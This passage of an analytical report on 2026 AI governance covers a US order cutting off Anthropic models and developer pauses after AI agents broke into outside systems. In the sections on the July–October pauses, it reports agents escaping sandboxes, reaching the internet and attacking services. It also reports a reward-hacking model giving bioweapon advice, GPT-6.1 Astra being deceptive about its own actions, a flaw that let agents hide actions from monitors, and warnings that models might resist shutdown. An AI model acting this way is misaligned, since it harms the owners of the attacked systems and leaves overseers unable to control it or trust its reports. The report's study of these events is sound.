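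On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the government could argue that the case was moot. Legion could reply that under *Laidlaw* a defendant does not ordinarily make a case moot by voluntarily stopping the challenged conduct, and that Lutnick had expressly kept the option of reimposing controls.

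The law firm Steptoe advised businesses not to let anything critical depend on a single model, and pointed out that global firms might have to decide by citizenship which staff could use which tools. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told developers and customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. Security specialists complained that the order disarmed defenders. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

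Abroad, Washington's power to issue the order mattered more than its reason for doing so. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the episode a warning about relying too heavily on certain models, Shivaram reported in *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation*. Some European lawmakers called the US power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI, according to Sobhan. Anthropic's insistence that Fable 5 was safe offered foreign users little comfort because it had not kept the model online.

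After the order, other developers could no longer be sure that they were free to refuse a government request to restrict a model. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The June executive order on AI describes such cooperation as voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". One person familiar with the June order described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

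Some observers thought the government was right to step in. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards. It argued that if users could easily get around Fable 5's safeguards, the risk might be large enough to prompt government intervention in any other technology. This is a reasonable case for having the power to suspend a model, but Anthropic, citing its tests, disputed that the safeguards were easy to get around.

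According to Steptoe, Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said he agreed with the administration and found it "very concerning" how far the models extended into federal and financial systems. On 3 August he and four other senators signed the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which calls the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warns that customers and allies may turn to Chinese models. The senators asked how officials would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and repairable flaws from capabilities that pose an unacceptable risk, and how a company could present technical evidence or appeal.

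## July to October 2026: training and releases paused after agents reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic then searched its records and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Meta had seen similar escapes in its internal tests and that the UK's AI Security Institute had counted 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models.

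OpenAI and Anthropic responded by pausing a good deal of work, nearly all of it within their research operations. They stopped training runs, tests and internal use, but kept their released products online.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

OpenAI disclosed the earliest pause on 20 July, after it had ended, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company had trained a model to work alone for very long periods. Staff were using it under monitoring when OpenAI noticed that it kept looking for ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. OpenAI withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on these failures, trained it further, and built a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the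 unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity.

OpenAI presented this as a success for introducing models gradually. It told outsiders most of what they would want to know about a pause, but left out the dates, the number of cases it had replayed and the proportion of unwanted actions that still got through. On the day it published this account, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* it released in August.

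OpenAI then stopped all work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each piece of work separately to decide whether it could resume.

A pause with a different trigger followed on 7 August. Astra, a model in development, had done so well in several days of tests that OpenAI concluded it "cannot rule out" the Critical level of hacking capability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached this conclusion the night before, and no other pause that summer became public so quickly. The company stopped all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security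 requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring. Each activity could restart once it met them, so the pause had no single end date. OpenAI added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

Axios' headline, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), went further than OpenAI's post, which announced a pause in internal work but did not mention postponing the release. OpenAI confirmed the delay on 1 September, when it acknowledged that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release".

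On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that this pause was over, but that OpenAI's largest planned RL run and many Astra and hacking-related experiments remained on hold. Fortune reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the expense will continue because the new monitoring uses computing power, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20 additional units for every 100 used by the monitored models.

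The new monitoring includes a rule for much smaller pauses. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This applies the rule "stop unless shown safe" to a single task, though an agent could continue for about an hour under these targets after the system first flagged it.

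OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August and announced it four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its explanation had changed slightly since mid-August, when the restart depended on smaller tests, working safeguards and "more evidence of alignment". In September, OpenAI attributed the restart to the new safety and security requirements. It gave alignment results for Astra, but not for the later versions that this run was meant to train.

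In its August post, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its Preparedness Framework. Some readers took the post to admit more than that. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had said the framework was obsolete for models that can hack by themselves. In its policy newsletter, OpenAI presented the slowdown as a way "to accelerate work on safeguards".

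In September, however, OpenAI conceded more than it had in August, perhaps without meaning to. It promised to respond, if necessary by slowing or stopping, whenever it found that proceeding "would pose an unacceptable safety risk", and wrote that with the RL pause it had "put this commitment into action". Taken literally, this means OpenAI thought continuing would have been unacceptably risky. In August it had described the pause more mildly, as taking the time necessary to meet its own standards, so a lawyer suing OpenAI would quote the September statement instead.

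### Anthropic's summer pauses

Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After the incidents, it had stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking skills of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests of this kind. For several weeks, it had also paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

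Anthropic resumed its internal tests after building a classifier that detects attempts to escape from a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers had to commit to new practices. By default, they must run tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. They must have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision before the real test. They must also tell the model explicitly what it may not touch and monitor it continuously.

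Reuters led its report on the post with the news that external testing had resumed, whereas Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had not specified when the pause in that testing would end. Anthropic did state that external tests had resumed, but in a passage on practices for partners, some way below its account of the pause. A one-line statement of what had stopped and what had restarted would have prevented the confusion.

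Most RL had also resumed by the end of August. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review, and others for an improved classifier. An experiment gave Anthropic a reason to concentrate on these environments. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real ones in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, and to satisfy an automated grader, it gave advice on making bioweapons. No publicly available Claude model that Anthropic tested in the same hacking simulations behaved as badly. The experiment supports pausing faulty environments, although Anthropic did not claim that cheating in training was the only cause of the July incidents.

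The August post also gave details of the two earlier interventions that Perez recorded. In February Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview after seeing the model learn to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after repairing them. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and paused development of most new product features. It set each team "strict exit criteria" for returning to its normal work, but did not publish them.

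### Eleven days in September

OpenAI announced its broadest pause on 25 September. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), quoted the company's plan to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. It is unclear whether "with tool-use" applies only to inference or to the whole list. Most news reports described a halt to training. OpenAI's later announcement of the restart mentioned reinforcement learning and internal inference, so pretraining, which seldom involves tools, may never have stopped.

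Reports also disagree about when the trigger occurred, which was a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated report, dates it to 2 September, probably a misprint for 20 September, the date that Press Trust of India gives. ANI also quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which means the pause began on 20 September.

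The date of the escape affects how to judge OpenAI's response. If the model escaped on 2 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day and let training run for another 18 days. If it escaped on the more likely date, OpenAI stopped training almost at once and told the public within five days.

The Associated Press (2026) connected the pause with OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. That disclosure came in the same week and may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI gave the configuration error as the reason.

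OpenAI promised to resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards, which was a weak exit condition because nobody outside the company could tell whether it had been met. Its work during the pause was more substantial. OpenAI set teams of its own AI agents to break out of its research environments, and they escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents that should have been isolated from them. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and barred its training environments from the internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that updated versions of Brotli have since been released.

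OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training 22 days earlier, three days after Florida requested an injunction. The company had cited the pause in its response to that request. Anyone following the case in the press in mid-October would have thought training was still paused.

| What stopped | Trigger | What ended the pause | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-horizon model | The model got around restrictions | New tests, further training and a new monitor | 20 July, weeks after limited use resumed |
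| OpenAI: frontier models running code or using internet tools in research | Hugging Face attack | Review of each piece of work | 18 August |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Astra's test results | Each activity could restart once it met the standard | 7 August, within a day |
| OpenAI: RL on models intended for release, for two weeks | Hugging Face attack | Stronger isolation and monitoring | 18 August, after the pause |
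| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results | New safety and security requirements; restarted 28 August | Hold on 18 August, restart on 1 September |
| Anthropic: external hacking tests of unreleased models | Incidents reported on 30 July | New practices for outside testers | 31 August, after the pause |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Same incidents | A new classifier; some environments still paused on 31 August | 31 August |
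| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet on 20 September | Attacks by OpenAI's own agents, then repairs; resumed 1 October | Pause on 25 September, restart on 23 October |

In every case the developer decided both when to stop and when it had done enough to restart.

### Faults in containment, confidence in products

Both companies admitted that they had failed to contain their agents during research. OpenAI conceded that it had not monitored all training and inference in which models used tools. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic admitted "a failure of operational security" and wrote that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It also described two faults in its models, which may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet and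 were willing to do harm there to complete a narrow task.

Neither company conceded that its released products were dangerous. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* again distinguished research from customer use, because models in development may not have finished their safety training. Anthropic pointed out that its generally released models have classifiers that block prohibited hacking, whereas testers had used models with those safeguards reduced.

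This distinction is reasonable. Testers remove safeguards on purpose because they can't otherwise measure what a model can do, while a customer who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet is using a model with its safeguards in place. An accident in a test of the unprotected model is therefore weak evidence about the protected one, but it does show what the safeguards have to prevent. If the underlying model will attack real systems to finish a task, the product's safety depends heavily on classifiers and monitors that rarely fail.

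The distinction is weakest for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic's partners were already using, also without hacking safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing practices for these partners to follow. Faulty containment also does not explain every incident, because the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the test where the model took unauthorised actions. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The admission concerns how the company had cleared models for use, though it stops short of calling any product unsafe.

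Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presented Anthropic's and OpenAI's pauses as much the same. They were similar in scope, but Anthropic conceded more about how its models behave, while OpenAI's concessions in August were mostly about monitoring and infrastructure.

### GPT-6 Astra, from uncertainty to release

OpenAI went ahead with a release less than four weeks after its "cannot rule out" statement. Under its framework, a model is Critical for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

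The evidence became stronger during August. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it took control of a computer through a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

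OpenAI concluded in the same post that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Two days later it began giving the model to a limited number of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

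OpenAI paused some work on Astra while it was unsure how dangerous the model's skills were, and released the model two days after announcing that those skills were as dangerous as it had feared. The release doesn't necessarily contradict the pause, because the condition for ending the pause concerned safeguards and OpenAI never said that Astra would have to turn out to be less capable.

It is harder to say whether the safeguards were good enough. On OpenAI's set of hacking requests disguised by jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers or later monitoring would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. With its product safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do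 so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it covers only one known kind of misconduct, in a simulation that OpenAI itself designed and ran. The next version of Astra did worse at respecting limits.

### GPT-6.1 Astra misses the bar

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release as soon as October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Associated Press reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, the model went beyond what users had asked for, sometimes without their permission, and was more deceptive than GPT-6 about what it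 had and had not done.

OpenAI had avoided this kind of concession for its released products. It had admitted that GPT-6 Astra had a dangerous skill but held that its safeguards were adequate, whereas it now admitted that GPT-6.1 itself behaved worse than its standard allowed. OpenAI gave up a release by admitting this, but it took on little legal risk because no customer had used the model and nobody could claim that it had injured them. The admission also reflected well on GPT-6 Astra, which by implication had met the standard. Still, Florida asked for its injunction on the same day, so OpenAI did not wait for the legal pressure to ease before making the admission. Its lawyers could present the decision as proof that its checks work, and the state's could present it as proof that unsafe behaviour was still appearing in its newest models.

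News organisations used different words for the decision. The Associated Press called it a delay, a Reuters headline described the model as shelved, and TechRadar used "pulls", "cancelled", "pause" and "delays" in a single article. Each word implies a different future for the model, and OpenAI had given no date or measurable exit condition that would settle the matter. TechRadar expected a modified version fairly soon. The decision will have been a release hold if OpenAI repairs GPT-6.1 and releases it, or a withdrawal before any public release if OpenAI releases a different model instead.

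The experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he also noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. His comparison may therefore be too strong, because a carmaker can say how often the brakes fail, while OpenAI had said only that the model did not meet a standard it had not described.

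Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was glad that a company would stop a release over safety tests, but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that a developer can train a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem without fixing the problem. This is a reason for caution about any repaired GPT-6.1 and about Astra's perfect record on a trap modelled on a known attack. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and argued that enforceable rules mattered more than slowing down.

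Meta had delayed a model from its Muse family earlier that month. As ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. In effect, he offered it as evidence that companies can be trusted to hold back their own models. Barez, by contrast, concluded from OpenAI's decision that a choice this important shouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process.

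### When the developer certifies the repair

The day before OpenAI announced that training had resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal safeguards, done earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards in its products. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

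OpenAI's assurance covered the safeguards in its products, so the status of any weaknesses that affected only its research systems, which prompted the September pause, is unclear. The assurance also implies that the product safeguards had weaknesses. This makes it harder to rely on OpenAI's earlier claim that those safeguards would have stopped the Hugging Face attack. It does not disprove the claim, because OpenAI based it on a test of that particular attack.

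In a carefully worded statement quoted by ANI, OpenAI said its own search had found no way out that agents could use "trivially" and also hide from its monitors. Agents could still have had a difficult route out, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. The statement is compatible with what METR and Redwood found, but it is much weaker than a claim that agents could not get out.

OpenAI's record that summer is a reason not to rely on its word alone. In August it described new controls meant to prevent a single compromised system from giving an agent access to the internet. On 28 August it restarted its largest RL run on the basis of its new requirements, and 23 days later a research model got onto the internet through a configuration error. The September incident shows that the company could be satisfied with its progress while a serious gap remained in its research systems. It doesn't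 show that OpenAI certified the August restart carelessly, because the company was still extending the controls that month and has not said whether they covered the environment that failed.

Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some RL environments as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. People who review their colleagues' work under pressure to resume it may accept innocent explanations too readily. Anthropic planned to involve METR in an independent review of its July incidents.

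An outside team can help estimate how many flaws a developer's own search has missed, which the developer cannot easily do alone. Suppose a developer finds 20 flaws in its environment, and outsiders working independently find 10. If 8 of those 10 are already on the developer's list, the developer has probably found about 80% of the total, so there are about 25 flaws (20 ÷ 0.8). Together the two teams have found 22, leaving about three undiscovered. If only 2 of the 10 are on the list, the estimate rises to 100 flaws, with 72 undiscovered. The real number is probably higher in both cases, because both teams tend to miss the flaws that are hard to find.

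OpenAI has not published enough to allow such an estimate. METR and Redwood found previously unknown vulnerabilities, which suggests that the company's own list was incomplete at the time, but they found them before the September repairs. OpenAI also relied on its own models to search for ways out, when part of what it was trying to establish was whether those models behave as intended.

Self-certification has advantages. OpenAI knows its systems better than any outside team could, and it could give its agents access and computing power that such a team would struggle to match. Those agents found real escape routes, which the company disclosed. An independent check would also have lengthened an 11-day pause while rivals were still training. But METR and Redwood could have retried their own exploits on the repaired systems without repeating the whole search. This would have shown whether OpenAI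 had fixed at least the faults that outsiders already knew about.

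## November 2026: Anthropic delays a model and says no incident caused it

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model because it had raised its own standard for starting and did not yet meet the new one. By his account, no incident caused the delay, whereas each of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed something a model had done in a test or in a real system.

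### The September essay and the October prospectus

In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had sped up sharply since the summer. His second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

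He proposed that developers accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outside evaluators to confirm it, rather than halting training. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI then made the same commitment, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted on his blog, thezvi.

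Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market flotation on 26 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's November essay, says Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had postponed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the weights better against theft. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes a warning in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors.

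Investors therefore learned of the delay five weeks before the essay, in a document that described it as a security measure and warned what such measures might cost. In November Amodei presented the delay as an example for other companies to follow and gave the quality of the model's alignment as a second reason. That reason is more awkward than security because weak alignment is a fault in the model itself, not just a risk that someone will steal it. Anthropic had already disclosed that kind of risk to investors, however. The Straits Times quoted warnings from the prospectus that Anthropic's models might "resist shutdown" or behave in ways "resembling blackmail".

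In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus also published on thezvi, Mowshowitz concluded that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that apart from the evaluators it would pace the frontier only if the whole industry did. Yet Anthropic had by then decided on one delay of its own. That decision is compatible with his reading if the company thinks it can accept a six-week delay alone but not a much longer one.

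### What stopped, and what would restart it

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as writing that training the next generation of models would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic had therefore moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson).

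The delay therefore ends when Anthropic itself is satisfied. The company now assesses the risks before each more powerful training run, and its Responsible Scaling Officer signs the assessment, according to Freedom Bunker. Presumably that officer must approve the January start. Smaller-scale internal research continues during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

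Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest list of what the company is doing during the delay. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is replacing outside software with its own, written with Claude's help. It is also working on its RL environments and pretraining data to improve alignment, and it assesses significant new algorithms for safety before using them in training.

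The security work is easier to judge than the alignment work. A cluster is either restricted or not, and testers can try to steal something from it. But nobody can measure the alignment of a model that doesn't exist yet. In January Anthropic will be able to say that it has better data and environments, but its claim that they will produce a better model will still be a prediction.

The release pause has a different cause. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, safeguards that he had found did not meet the standard for more capable models. He gave no end date for this pause and no numerical target for the classifiers.

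He also did not name the models. On 9 November, three weeks before the essay, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. Freedom Bunker called them Anthropic's most powerful models to date. Releasing Mythos 5.2 does not conflict with the pause, because a release to vetted organisations is not a general one. Fable 5.2 could have been released because the pause had not yet begun, or because Anthropic judged that its classifiers were good enough for that model but not for later ones.

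Under both explanations, the pause covers unreleased models more capable than Fable 5.2 and doesn't affect models already on sale. Amodei's aside that Anthropic was "pushing back some model launches" suggests that at least two launches were affected. Freedom Bunker reported that people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI had described unreleased models far more capable than anything the two companies had shipped. Customers lose little at first from a pause that starts just after a major release, but they lose more as rivals release newer models.

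Separately, Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei described the delay in the past tense and did not say whether the model was one of those now held back from the public.

### The 14-day wait

Under the remaining measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each future model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The rule, which Amodei called experimental, is meant to give people time to study a new model before it starts work on its successor. He compared such waits to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Work on security and alignment is exempt and can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use, Business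 Today reported.

The wait ends after 14 days, whatever the company has learned by then. An insider can check it more easily than any of the other measures, but it is also the least demanding, since no test has to succeed. Anthropic presumably also decides which models advance the frontier.

How much the rule slows research depends on how useful the new model would have been. If the new model would have doubled researchers' speed, they lose a week during the 14-day wait, because they could have done the same work in seven days. If it would have made them only 10% faster, they lose about 1.3 days (14 − 14/1.1). The rule therefore slows research most when self-improvement is strongest, which fits the comparison with a control rod.

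But the loss can never exceed 14 days per model. If every model had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there could still be 26 generations in a year. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would allow four to six generations a year.

### A denial and an admission in one paragraph

Amodei wrote that the pretraining delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents or a credible concern" that one had occurred. A few lines earlier, he had admitted that Anthropic's alignment and security were below the standard it now required. The two statements are consistent because he denied only that an actual or suspected incident caused the delay, and safeguards can fall short of a new standard without one.

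The invented chatbot Marlow shows how this can happen. Suppose its developer has now made the roughly 3,000 attempts needed to support its limit of 1 in 1,000, all without success. The developer then decides that Marlow's more capable successor must be ten times safer, with a limit of 1 in 10,000. Supporting that limit takes about 30,000 attempts without a success (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). When the developer raises the standard, it is about 27,000 attempts short, although nobody has been hurt and no test has failed.

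Amodei's denial covers only "this delay", meaning the pretraining delay. Amodei made no such statement about the release pause. The reason for that pause was a finding about the classifiers.

A system can also have security weaknesses without having had an incident. Anthropic found more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems but said no security incident caused the delay. According to Mathur, Amodei said that AI-driven searches were turning up similar numbers of issues across the industry.

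Incidents had nevertheless helped to change his mind about the pace of development. In September, he cited the Hugging Face attack, acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic, and wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. According to Freedom Bunker, the prospectus disclosed that four Anthropic models had been involved in such intrusions. If Anthropic raised its standard partly because of that summer's incidents, they were among the causes of the delay, even though none of them triggered it.

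In the days before the essay, rumours also spread that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not confirmed them and that some experts thought the claims overblown. Such a discovery would not count as an incident, so the denial does not strictly rule it out as a reason for the delay. It is an unlikely reason, though, because Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, a month before the rumours spread. The rumours could more plausibly be related to the release pause, which has no published start date, but no public evidence connects the two.

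### Why the share price says little

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45, ABC News reported. The rise is not enough to conclude that investors approved of the delay or thought it too small to matter.

The prospectus had already disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining. The release pause, the 14-day wait, the staff transfers and the proposals for legislation were new on 30 November, and nobody can tell from one closing price how investors valued each of them. Roughly half of the rise had come by early trading. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported the shares at $98.85 at that point, up about 8%.

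The stock was already volatile, so a large move on any one day needs no special explanation. Anthropic had sold its shares at $83 on 19 November, and the price fell below that the following week before recovering to $91.88 by the last close before the essay. Scripps News put the company's value at $2 trillion on its first day of trading and about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, a fall of about 35% in under two weeks.

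Monday's rise may instead have come from traders buying ahead of an index change. Funds that track the Nasdaq 100 must buy a company's shares when it joins, and Anthropic will join on 21 December, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). But Nasdaq announced this on Thursday 3 December, three days after the essay, so it can explain the rise only if traders expected it. Joining also doesn't guarantee a gain, since SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day it entered the index in July. The encryption rumours may also have lifted Anthropic's shares, because investors can value a company more highly when they suspect it has made a breakthrough, even if the same suspicion alarms security specialists.

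### The case that it was a sacrifice

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported. If a model brings in most of its revenue in its first 26 weeks, a six-week delay means Anthropic must rely on the previous model for almost a quarter longer, while competitors release newer products. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Since late 2025, Anthropic has also committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, which it owes regardless of how much it earns.

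Anthropic made other sacrifices besides the delay. Nolan reported that it had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security and related work, and that the more than 100 now following them include several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. A LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, made this point under StanislavKrym's post and said the company's position was rational. A developer that believes it is safer than its rivals has reason to ask everyone to slow down, and to slow down only a little itself if they refuse.

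The same commenter said that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic lost less ground to OpenAI, its closest rival, than a six-week delay would suggest, though it still lost ground to Google. Idle computers need not be a large expense either, because Anthropic can use them for smaller experiments, RL on existing models or serving customers. The company has not published an estimate of the delay's cost. The evidence suggests that the delay was a significant setback, but a smaller one than losing six weeks of progress.

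### The case that it was meant to bind competitors

One sceptic, an X user quoted by Freedom Bunker, wrote that Anthropic had missed its schedule, rebranded the delay as "heroic moral restraint" and asked for a law that would make competitors wait for it to catch up. The suspicion has some basis. Leads in the industry are so short that a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days could erase much of one, which would benefit Anthropic if Google is ahead.

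Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected more generally that rules for frontier developers favour those that can afford large legal teams. He also argued that Amodei had given no thought to controlling the officials who would decide when to switch AI off.

Amodei openly says he wants to influence his rivals. He calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses "market-like forces" to spread them. The company tells recruits to let other employers know which of its practices attracted them, and those employers then take an interest. On this view, a delay can influence rivals only if they hear about it, so publicity is poor evidence that the delay is fake.

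The date of the prospectus weakens the charge of rebranding. Anthropic disclosed the delay in October, before pretraining was due to begin, so it did not invent the explanation after missing a deadline, though it may already have known that it would miss one. Amodei's legislative proposals also fit badly with a plan to protect Anthropic alone. The proposed wait would bind his own company for at least four times as long as its voluntary rule does, and he opposes broad limits on state regulation and protection from lawsuits, both of which an established company would normally want from a federal law.

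Other large developers showed little sign of following Anthropic's example. OpenAI had matched the September promise on evaluators, but the first coverage of the November essay included no reply from the company. Google kept releasing models, and one of its executives, Logan Kilpatrick, had spoken in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" there. Mark Zuckerberg, responding to the September essay, said that companies should police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. None of this was a direct response to the delay, but it suggests that the delay had not yet slowed other developers by early December.

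### The case that it was too little

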